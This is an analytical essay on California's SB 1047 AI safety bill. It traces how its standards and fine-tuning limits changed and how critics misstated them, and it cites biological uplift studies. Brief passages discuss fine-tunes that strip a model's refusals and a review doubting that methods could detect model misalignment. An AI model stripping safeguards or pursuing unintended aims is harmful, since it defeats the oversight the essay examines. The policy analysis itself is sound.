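The earliest complaints were the most accurate. In April, Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote that achieving a positive safety determination "appears effectively impossible". It noted that developers had to decide before training, and that the bill counted capabilities that would emerge only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Because the text contained the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility", this was a defensible opinion about a hard test, whether or not testing can rule out a capability. But the letter's claim that developers had to guard against "every conceivable harm" was wrong, because the bill covered only a short list of catastrophes and others of comparable severity.

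In May, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, complained that it was unclear what a "reasonable margin for safety" would be. The objection was fair, and the June 5 text kept the phrase without defining it.

As amended on June 5, the bill defined reasonable assurance in a way that expressly ruled out both full and practical certainty. ALEC Action (2024) says that it and representatives of eight other organizations submitted a joint letter to the legislature on June 14. The letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, stated that the limited duty exemption "would require developers to guarantee that their models cannot be misused". It also discussed the $100 million threshold, which was added on June 5, so the signatories were working from the amended text. The copy published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) lists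 technology policy specialists from several research organizations among the signatories.

The text contradicts the letter's claim. Nobody had to seek the exemption, and a developer that did needed less than a guarantee. The June 5 text, which protected developers who made good-faith errors, also did not require a guarantee in the sense of a promise to pay if something went wrong, whoever was at fault.

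The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which favored the bill, used the word four days after the signatories did. It wrote that the original developer was "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model that others had fine-tuned, up to a certain limit. The committee was discussing who would be responsible for altered models, and its wording did not change the standard in the bill. But if a committee that was rewriting the bill could use "guaranteeing" loosely, an opponent could have done so honestly.

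A second document from Chamber of Progress, which quoted the June 5 wording selectively, is harder to excuse. It claimed that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that the model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. The bill had the words "provide reasonable assurance that" just before this passage, and omitting them turned a standard of confidence into a statement of fact. The document also presented an optional exemption as mandatory for every developer of a covered model. It misrepresented the bill, even if the omission was careless.

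Researchers at Caltech also opposed the bill in a letter, which Brookings quoted as calling the required confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings replied that when the letter came out, the bill required only reasonable assurance and explicitly not certainty. That places the letter between June 5 and August 19. Brookings agreed that certainty about every possible use was impossible, because it is hard to discover everything a model can do and developers were still working out how to try. The two sides therefore disagreed about what the bill required, and its definition of reasonable assurance supports Brookings. The researchers would have had a stronger case if they had argued that testing was too immature to support even high confidence.

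Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, made a similar argument in *Fortune* on August 6. As CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, summarized it, developers cannot "predict every possible use of their model", and this is especially true of "budding coders and entrepreneurs". That is correct, but the bill did not require such predictions. The then-current July 3 text required reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer can test whether its model gives useful help with making a nerve agent without predicting every other use. Very few budding coders could afford to train a covered model anyway. Li's remark is misleading in Saul's sense because it is true, but a reader would naturally conclude from it that the bill required the impossible.

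CalChamber's August 9 article also contained a plainer error. It said developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training, but amendments had made that step optional in April and removed it in June.

"Certify" was fairer than "prove" or "guarantee", because until August 19 the bill did require certifications under penalty of perjury. In an August 15 letter to Newsom, eight members of California's congressional delegation wrote that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, later quoted the passage in a letter asking for a veto. But the certifications covered compliance and an assessment of the risks, including the risk that the safety protocol would fail. Assessing that risk would make little sense if the bill required a guarantee of outcomes.

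By the time NetChoice wrote to Newsom, the standard had changed again, to "reasonable care". NetChoice told him that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models "won't create harm". That wording only makes sense with the old standard, since one can provide assurance that something won't happen, but care describes how one acts. NetChoice had adopted the new term but mistakenly kept the supposed promise about results.

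A September coalition letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) still claimed that the original developer was "being asked to make guarantees" about what third parties might do with a model years or even decades later. It compared this to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever misuse an engine. The developer's responsibility for models altered by others was a real concern, but the final text required the developer to take reasonable care, as negligence law already requires of engine designers. Of all the versions of the "guarantee" claim, this one had the least support in the bill as it then stood.

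### What the August change gained and lost

Andreessen Horowitz made a better objection in its August 2 letter. The firm quoted the definition of reasonable assurance accurately, but complained that it explained only what the term did not mean and gave no guidance short of certainty. This criticism was fair, because a developer that was 80 percent confident in its model's safety could not tell from the bill whether that was enough. Auditing and nuclear practice suggest that it was not, but the bill did not refer to either. The objection does not support the claim that developers had to guarantee safety, since the definition it relies on did not require certainty.

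Brookings argued that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, but accepted that the term was less well established than reasonable care, which has hundreds of years of precedent. It thought the August change to reasonable care would probably reduce rigor in safety and increase legal certainty. It also thought misrepresentation had probably helped cause the change, although a drafter could have found the vagueness objection persuasive without believing any of the false claims.

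Some of the gain in clarity came from the four considerations in the final text. The California Legislature's June 5 text had directed the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that took into account such things as the rigor of a developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. The state's Judicial Council could adopt the instructions or ignore them. The August text put a very similar list into the statute, so developers would have known from the start what a court would look at. On August 19 the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had criticized the previous version, credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" but said the bill's underlying approach still had substantial problems.

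This gain is easy to overestimate, because courts have long experience of judging the care taken by drivers and surgeons but none with developers of frontier models. A company would have known the question a jury had to answer, but not how the jury would answer it. Other developers' practices offered some guidance, but matching them would not have guaranteed safety from a lawsuit. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions, the owners of two tugs lost a case over barges that sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs did at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Because the bill made its considerations "not conclusive", a California court could have reached the same conclusion about AI developers.

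The loss in rigor is clearest when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a developer has run the best available tests and still cannot tell whether its model would seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Under the July 3 wording, its protocol would not have provided reasonable assurance, so the developer would have had to find better tests, add safeguards or wait. Under the August wording, it could have argued that it had done everything a careful developer would do. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would still have applied, but the Attorney General would have had to use the same inconclusive evidence to show that the risk was unreasonable. Tests are most likely to be inconclusive for new kinds of danger, which were the bill's main concern.

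How much protection this change removed depends on how strictly a court would have read "reasonable assurance." If the court had required high confidence, as auditing practice does, the loss was substantial. If it had accepted any competent effort, the two standards would have been close in practice, and the familiar one was preferable. The first reading seems more likely, because "assurance" normally refers to confidence in a result. On that reading, the legislature gave up a demanding standard that it had not finished defining for a weaker one that courts knew how to apply. It chose a softer form again the following year, when the statement of findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mentioned "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

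## What was a "hazardous capability", and could a developer rule one out?

From June 5 to June 20, 2024, a developer that wanted the limited duty exemption needed reasonable assurance that its model had no "hazardous capability". That term also had drafting problems largely unrelated to how confident the developer had to be.

### The listed harms

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its June 5 version, a hazardous capability was a covered model's capability to be used to enable any of these harms:

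- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it with the necessary mental state, and that injures someone or steals or harms property
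- other "grave threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity

The definition concerned what people could do with a model, so a model that had never hurt anyone could still meet it. The $500 million figure was hard to apply, though it was neither vague nor ambiguous. In comments quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said the figure would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing" and asked Wiener to drop it. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a replica of a power company's network, but the cost of a real attack would depend on how long the power stayed off.

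The last item on the list was vague, but courts tend to read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the other items. They also avoid readings that make other words pointless. A nervous reader could take the last item to cover anything that did $500 million of damage, including thousands of unrelated email frauds, but then it would hardly matter that the second item was limited to critical infrastructure and the third to autonomous models. Even on the narrower reading, a crop disease that ruined a harvest without killing anyone might or might not have counted.

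### More difficult than what?

A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not make a poisoning easier, so that ability did not count. "Significantly" is vague, and the bill did not say how to measure difficulty. It was therefore unclear whether a capability would count if it saved an attacker time but no money, or replaced an expert the attacker could have hired.

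On June 5 the legislature added a few words to this clause, which now made the comparison with having no access to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, took this to mean that an exempt model could not have a hazardous capability. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz first read it the same way in *SB 1047 is weakened* (2024), then passed on a different reading from Charles Foster. On Foster's reading, the new baseline was an imagined attacker who already had every exempt model, and the question was how much the new model added.

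Foster's reading fits the grammar better, because the added words describe the models that the attacker lacks. But the June 5 text was circular on either reading. Whether a model had a hazardous capability depended on which models qualified for the exemption, which in turn depended on which models had a hazardous capability. Developers could not resolve this circularity on MultiState's reading, but on Foster's they could start with the first covered model, compare it with the tools that already existed, and work forward.

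Working forward also has a problem, because each model can qualify for the exemption even if the models together make an attack much easier. Suppose that an attack takes 100 days to prepare with a search engine, that each new model cuts the time by a fifth, and that "significantly more difficult" means taking at least 50 percent longer. The first model cuts the time to 80 days. Preparing the attack without it takes only 25 percent longer, so the model qualifies for the exemption and joins the baseline. The second model, at 64 days, and the third, at about 51 days, qualify for the same reason. An attacker with none of the three would need almost twice as long as one with all of them. Under the earlier wording, the second model would already have failed, since 100 days is 56 percent longer than 64. A model evaluator who commented on Mowshowitz's post feared that a rising baseline would leave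 nothing to enforce.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) disliked the comparison for another reason. It imagined an autonomous robot on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. A wildfire is a better example, since one robot with a knife would probably not do enough harm to count anyway. The bill might not cover an autonomous machine that started a fire and did $500 million of damage, because a person with a match could do the same.

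The bill's text is ambiguous about whether it covers the machine. It referred to enabling a harm "in a way that would be" significantly more difficult without the model. If the fire itself has to be more difficult to cause without the model, the bill doesn't cover the machine. If only the way the fire started has to be more difficult, the bill does cover it, because without the model no machine could have acted by itself. Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude information that was easy to find elsewhere, a much narrower purpose than their wording suggested.

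The privacy committee also complained that the bill alternated between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm" and defined them through each other. A critical harm was any harm listed in the definition of hazardous capability, and a hazardous capability was the capability to enable one of those harms. The definitions were roundabout but not really circular, because the list of harms did not depend on either term. They did leave unclear whether the comparison was part of the definition of critical harm. The committee assumed it was, although that definition referred only to "a harm listed". When the committee quoted the comparison clause, it left out the words added on June 5, and its analysis did not mention the actual circularity, which was between hazardous capability and the exemption.

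### Expert modifications and the margin for safety

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. SIIA called this definition overbroad, saying it counted what happens when third parties "essentially jailbreak the model", or get around its safeguards. But there is a good reason for such a clause. Attackers can remove safeguards, so testers have to remove them too. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain a lot of information about them, and a test that stops when the model refuses measures only the safeguard.

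The text defined post-training modification to include additional training and combining the model with other software, and it did not limit how much of either the experts could do. With enough additional training, experts could give almost any model a dangerous capability, so on a literal reading almost no model could pass. A court might have borrowed, as a limit, the bill's rule that fine-tuning with more than 25 percent of the original compute produced a separate model. For a model at the 10^26 threshold, that would still have allowed 2.5 × 10^25 operations of further training. By the privacy committee's estimate, this was about two and a half times the compute used to train the most advanced models of the day.

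The exemption also required that the model not "come close" to a hazardous capability "when accounting for a reasonable margin for safety". This could require one buffer or two. Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks a hazardous capability and ten points is a reasonable margin. If "close" means within the margin, a model that scores 68 qualifies for the exemption. If the developer has to subtract the margin and then stay well clear of the result, 68 may be too close to 70. SIIA objected more simply that nobody could tell how close was too close. It was right, and legal interpretation would not have helped, because there was no agreed scale for measuring the distance.

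A developer claiming the exemption also had to apply all relevant "covered guidance", which included industry best practices. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported in April that Wiener had left this open on purpose because the field was changing, but called the language "arguably overly vague".

### The Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22"

The California Chamber of Commerce and its coalition argued that the bill made it impossible to train a frontier model. They wrote that a developer has to train a model to test it, but could not train it until determining that it was safe. They called this a "perpetual catch-22".

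They were right that a model is hard to judge before training. Wiener himself told the Senate Judiciary Committee that average performance rises predictably with training compute, but that performance on any individual task is less predictable. Helping with a particular weapon is one such task. He also said that without testing it was impossible to rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models. The committee expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination before training. In June the privacy committee called the timing confusing too.

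But the bill did not stop a developer from training a model that it could not yet judge. The California Legislature's June 5 text set out this sequence:

1. Before training, a developer could claim the exemption by comparison. The planned model had to perform worse on all relevant benchmarks than an exempt model, or than a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, and be no more capable in general.
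2. A developer without the exemption could train under section 22603(b), which required cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol, among other safeguards.
3. After training, the developer had to test the model, and could claim the exemption if the results supported it.
4. If the model still did not qualify, the developer could release it with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

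The early route suited companies that trailed the leaders and could point to a stronger model already known to be safe. The leaders would normally train first and test afterward, so the Chamber's claim that a developer "cannot train a model until such a determination is made" was false.

The Senate Judiciary Committee had explained this in its analysis for the April 2 hearing, directly below the coalition's argument. The bill then required developers to determine *whether* they could make a positive safety determination, and let them train under safeguards if they could not. Three days after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) again wrote that the bill would require developers to make a positive safety determination before training. The April 16 amendments then made even the inquiry optional. By June the coalition had replaced the term "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption",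 but it still concluded that the bill prevented developers from training frontier models.

Others also misread the clause. MultiState wrote that the bill would require developers to determine whether they qualified for the exemption. The privacy committee quoted the Chamber's argument to explain why developers were in an "impossible position", so the mistake could be honest. The Chamber had less excuse than most, because a legislative committee had already answered its argument in writing.

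Two other clauses would have given the Chamber a better case. A developer without the exemption could not start training a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. That did require a judgment about a model that did not yet exist. The other clause contained a drafting error. The June 5 amendments deleted the benchmarks from the definition of a covered model, but for two weeks the early route to the exemption still required developers to compare models on the benchmarks "relevant under" that definition.

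The June 20 rewrite removed both clauses along with the rest of the exemption. This was an odd victory for the Chamber, because the exemption was optional and was the only way a developer of a very large but harmless model could avoid most of the bill's duties. Mowshowitz had praised it earlier that month for handling such false alarms, and complained that people had willfully misrepresented it.

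A smaller timing problem remained until August. Developers had to specify their tests before training, although testers often decide what to try next based on what they have just found. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would now record the specific tests before deployment. An August 23 coalition letter published by CCIA (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had touched on "the timing of training" but said they left most of the bill's core problems in place.

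### From hazardous capability to critical harm

The June 20 rewrite dropped the definition of "hazardous capability" and defined critical harm directly. It tied the developer's main safety duties to the risk of causing or enabling such harm. The definition of critical harm changed again before the legislature passed the bill, as the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows.

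| | June 5 | June 20 | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Same, but the model must carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it |
| Models acting on their own | $500 million of damage from conduct that would be a crime | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from conduct that would be a serious or violent felony | Same amounts, from conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
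| What did not count | Harms not significantly more difficult without a covered model | Harms from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" | Harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harms to which the model made no material contribution |

The June 20 text closed a gap in how the bill treated cyberattacks. Under the June 5 text, an attack that killed thousands of people but did little property damage could count only under the catch-all.

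The privacy committee replaced the comparison clause with the exclusion for public information, which it called "imperfect" from the start. The committee worried that AI models would in effect get legal protections designed for the internet under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The exclusion also did not account for the possibility that the public information had come from another advanced AI.

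A larger gap was that every step toward a biological weapon might appear somewhere in the scientific literature, so a model that found the right papers and put the steps in order would arguably have given out only public information. The August amendments addressed this by requiring that the information be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. Calvin wrote that expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to make and release a bioweapon would now count as a critical harm. The wording supports this, but imperfectly. An ordinary person can download many virology papers without understanding them, so each paper may be literally "accessible". The better argument is that the assembled instructions are new information because nobody has published them.

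The final text also brought back the comparison with a world without the model in another form, by covering only harms "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model. According to Calvin, a developer's model would not have materially enabled a harm if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. "Materially" is about as vague as "significantly" had been, though courts are more used to deciding questions of causation. The drafters did not use the word consistently, since one testing clause in the enrolled text still referred to "causing or enabling" a critical harm.

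The developer's task had also become easier. It now had to assess the danger and take reasonable care over safeguards, rather than show that a capability was absent to escape the bill's duties. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener said that the bill asked developers to mitigate such risks, not eliminate them, and that companies had just promised in South Korea to carry out safety evaluations. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that the eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom in August also objected that it was too early to standardize such evaluations, because federal agencies were still working on the standards.

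### Ruling out a capability in practice

The easiest way to look for a dangerous capability is to give the model questions and tasks it would have to handle to help an attacker. If it fails even after skilled testers have removed its safeguards and tried hard to get good answers, it probably cannot help much. The developer learns much less from a pass, because a model that can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to help a novice grow one. An uplift study tests this more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how well they do, which is close to what the bill's comparison clause required.

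OpenAI published an early uplift study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, in January 2024, a week before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Fifty biology experts and fifty students worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat, some with only the internet and others with GPT-4 as well. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. A developer in early 2024 could reasonably argue that existing models did not have the capability, although a study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

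That case was harder to make by May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model crossed Anthropic's threshold, which was giving significant help with such weapons to people with a basic technical background. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for its earlier models.

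The model's system card, the report on testing that Anthropic published with it, described a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, each give or take 13 points. The ratio of about 2.5 was just under 2.8, the highest that Anthropic estimated would keep the risk acceptable. It estimated that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. If both averages were off by the full 13 points in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

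The phrases "come close" and "reasonable margin for safety" were meant to describe this problem. A developer with these results could not comfortably have claimed the exemption in the June 5 text. It could have released the model with added safeguards, as Anthropic did. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

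Written plans may exaggerate the danger, because laboratory work is difficult in ways that a plan does not show. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with just the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

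That is reassuring evidence about mid-2025 models, but even a trial of this size could not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances on a task. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and by the time the results appeared in 2026, developers had already released stronger models. A company that waited for such evidence before every release would fall far behind its competitors. Chamber of Progress's complaint that the safety determination was "effectively impossible" was too strong for the models of April 2024, but it fairly describes the position that leading developers have since reached on biological weapons.

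The evidence is even thinner for harm by a model acting on its own. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

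METR's reasoning gives some support to SB 1047's focus on what a model could do, because limited capability was the more convincing reason to think the risk was low. But that reason weakens as models become more capable. An exemption based on it would have been more useful to companies well behind the frontier than to the developers whose models most worried the bill's supporters.

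## Was a developer answerable for what others made of its model?

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them, so a law that regulates developers has to specify when someone else becomes responsible for an altered copy. SB 1047 called such copies "derivative models" and, from June 20, 2024, "covered model derivatives". The bill made the original developer responsible for the dangers of derivatives. But a person who altered a model beyond a certain limit had made a new model and, at least in principle, took on a developer's duties. The legislature changed that limit three times between June and August.

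| Text | Most fine-tuning that still left a derivative | Who answered for a model beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | No limit | No such case: the original developer always answered |
| June 5 | 25 percent of the original training compute | Probably the fine-tuner |
| June 20 and July 3 | 3 × 10^25 operations | The fine-tuner |
| August | 3 × 10^25 operations, with a $10 million cost condition added | The fine-tuner |

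### Unlimited alteration and the 25 percent limit

Under the May 16 text, a derivative was any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model, or a combination of a model with other software. The only exception was an "entirely independently trained" model. Suppose one company released a model trained with 10^26 operations, and another downloaded it and trained it for 10^27 more. The second company would have done ten elevenths of the computing, but its model would still have been a derivative. The bill placed its main duties on developers of models that were not derivatives, so the first company would have remained answerable. Brookings, which mostly defended the bill, counted this among the bill's "real problems", because a developer could alter another's model "indefinitely without transferring liability".

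Under the California Legislature's June 5 text, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. In *SB 1047 is weakened*, Mowshowitz called this "The Big Fix", though he wanted the text to say clearly that further training in the style of the original run counted as fine-tuning. Fine-tuners needed to know the original's training compute to calculate the percentage, and he noted that developers would now have to tell them.

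The fix left a gap, because a heavy fine-tune was no longer a derivative, but the June 5 text did not expressly make it a covered model either. If the compute and cost thresholds counted the original developer's training, the fine-tune was a covered model and the fine-tuner was responsible for it. If they counted only the fine-tuner's own work, a fine-tune of 3 × 10^25 operations belonged to neither category, and possibly nobody was responsible for it. Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, asked on one of the firm's podcasts whether someone who fine-tuned another company's model had to count the cost of the base model. The question was fair, because the June 5 text did not settle it, though counting all the training seems more natural, since the finished model depends on all of it.

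### The copy-and-paste loophole

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) found another defect in the June 5 text. The text counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, even if the copy belonged to the original developer. A developer could therefore train a model, copy it onto different machines and claim that the copy was exempt from most of the bill.

This reading follows the literal wording, but a court would probably have rejected it. Companies nearly always serve their customers from copies of the model they trained, so the exemption would have covered almost every release. The June 5 text also placed its release duties on the "developer of the nonderivative version of the covered model", which makes little sense unless those duties extended to other versions. The committee closed the loophole anyway by making developers responsible for both covered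 models and their derivatives.

### Could the original developer answer for a large fine-tune?

The June 20 text replaced the percentage with a flat limit. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, and below that the original developer stayed responsible. The two limits are equal for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and for larger models the flat limit moved responsibility to the fine-tuner after less fine-tuning. If the original model had taken 10^27 operations, a fine-tuner needed to add 3 percent, while the June 5 text had required more than 25 percent.

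The privacy committee doubted the limit in its own amendments. The original developer would have to answer for the model's safety until further training used nearly a third as much compute as the original training, and the committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." It noted that GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, while about 200,000 can begin to change a model's behavior. Training takes about the same number of operations for each token, so if the original training took 10^26 operations, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^18. The June 20 limit was about 20 million times that.

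But a change in behavior is not necessarily dangerous. A small fine-tune can give a model a new tone or stop it from refusing requests, while teaching it a new field of science generally takes much more data. The original developer can prepare for small fine-tunes by removing the safeguards and testing the model without them. It can't prepare for large ones this way, because someone with 3 × 10^25 operations and a private collection of laboratory records might create abilities that no test of the original would have found. The committee's doubt is therefore most convincing for fine-tunes near the limit.

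Lowering the limit to 10^18 operations would have required hobbyists to have safety protocols and outside audits. Compute indicates fairly well whether a fine-tuner can afford these duties, but it is a poor measure of how much danger the fine-tuning adds. The committee kept the limit and let the Frontier Model Division revise it from 2027.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) put the objection more strongly in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), complaining that developers would have to certify a model "entirely free of potential hazards" even if someone else removed all its protections. The letter relied on the "reasonably exclude the possibility" test, which the legislature deleted on June 5, and overstated what that test required. But NVCA was right that developers had to consider what their models could do without protections.

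### "Regardless of training costs"

Wiener had written that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In an August 2 letter to him, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a16z replied that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and that anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law".

The statement about costs was literally correct. The July 3 text was then the current version of the bill, and the fine-tuning clause that a16z quoted from it contained no dollar figure. Foley's *California Dreamin* (2024), a law firm's summary of that version, gave the limit for derivatives only in computing operations, and Orrick did the same for fine-tuned covered models.

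But that much computing is expensive. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour:

- 3 × 10^25 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 per second = 7.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds
- 7.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 20.8 million chip-hours
- 20.8 million chip-hours × $2 = about $42 million

The smallest fine-tuning job the bill covered would keep 10,000 chips busy for almost three months and cost tens of millions of dollars. Wiener's $100 million was therefore too high for fine-tunes, although elsewhere in his July 1 letter he had mentioned massive fine-tuning as a second way to be covered. A16z's phrase "regardless of training costs" was misleading in the opposite direction, because most readers would take it to mean that the bill covered cheap fine-tuning.

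The statement about modifying a model "in any way" was false. A16z correctly pointed out that a copy became a derivative after any modification unrelated to fine-tuning. But the bill imposed its safety duties on developers. From June 20, a developer was someone who trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one with enough compute to reach the limit. A startup that downloaded a covered model and connected it to its customer records would have made a derivative without becoming a developer, and the original developer would have stayed responsible. A16z cited the paragraphs defining a covered model and a derivative, but not the definition of a developer.

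Brookings rightly accused a16z of misconstruing that definition, but the example it quoted was the sentence about training costs, which was the more defensible of the two.

The a16z letter also mistakenly claimed that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning limit: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. Those models had passed 3 × 10^25 operations over their entire training, but the limit applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm identified no covered model and no fine-tune of one. It then predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. More models were likely to pass 10^26 operations as training runs grew, but the three it started from were not covered.

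A16z's best argument was about how the bill might apply in the future. It was wrong to say that the bill set "no requirements or guardrails" on the Frontier Model Division's power to revise the limits, because the committee's amendments required the Division to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. But the $100 million condition protected only those who trained a model from scratch. The bill had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning that would stop the Division from lowering that limit until it reached startups. Even if the limit stayed the same, it would have become cheaper to reach. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $42 million fine-tuning job would cost about $10 million after four.

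### The $10 million condition

Wiener's August amendments addressed this argument by adding a minimum cost for fine-tuning. Calvin explained that anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute for fine-tuning would not be a developer, and that no agency could change that. The amendments came a week after Mozilla (2024), with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, told Wiener that the bill had "significant room to be improved" to avoid harming the open-source community.

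At the prices assumed above, the new condition had no immediate effect, because any fine-tune that reached the compute limit already cost $42 million. It would have mattered only once computing became about four times cheaper. It also gave startups a figure they could check against their bills without counting operations.

Calvin described a second change: when several people fine-tuned the same model in turn, each would count only their own compute. If two companies each added 2 × 10^25 operations, neither would become a developer, though the model would have received 4 × 10^25 in total. Calvin expected common-law rules to stop people from coordinating to stay under the limit. If the companies acted independently, the text left unclear who would be answerable for the final model, which had arguably received too much fine-tuning to be a derivative.

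The drafters also inserted the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative, apparently by mistake. Section 22602(f)(3) of the California Legislature's enrolled text listed a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Together with the rule for new covered models, this produced the following result:

| Compute used in fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
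|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Not listed | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 operations | Not listed | New covered model |

At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The paragraph therefore covered fine-tunes that used between that many operations and 3 × 10^25, a range very few people would reach. It left out ordinary fine-tunes, including the cheap ones that remove safeguards.

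The definition's other paragraphs help only a little. One covered unmodified copies, which excludes fine-tuned ones, and another covered modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". The last covered a copy combined with other software, which might include a cheap fine-tune inside an app. But that paragraph set no upper limit on fine-tuning, so on the same reading even the largest fine-tune could count as a derivative if it were part of an app.

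The definition of a covered model offers a more promising solution. A cheaply fine-tuned copy still contains the results of the original training, so one can call it a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The company that performed the "initial training" would then remain its developer. But this reading makes most of the definition of a derivative redundant.

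A court would have had good reason to accept it anyway. Companies fine-tune nearly every model before release so that it follows instructions. If a cheap fine-tune were neither a covered model nor a derivative, a developer could have escaped the release duties through fine-tuning it would have done anyway, reopening the copy-and-paste loophole in a slightly different form. Other clauses also suggest that the drafters meant to include cheap fine-tuning. Section 22603(a)(3)(D) required the developer to explain how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, whatever it cost. Most likely, someone copied the cost condition from one definition to the other without reversing it.

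The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the same wording in the August 22 version and the enrolled bill, so both houses passed the text with the mistake in it. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, repeated the $10 million condition for derivatives without comment and misread "not exceeding" as "at least". Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) called the definitions "expansive". The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog told its readers that responsibility for a cheap fine-tune would rest with the original model. That was surely the intention, but paragraph (f)(3) did not provide for it. The error played no visible part in the debate, even if some critics noticed it.

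### Releasing open weights

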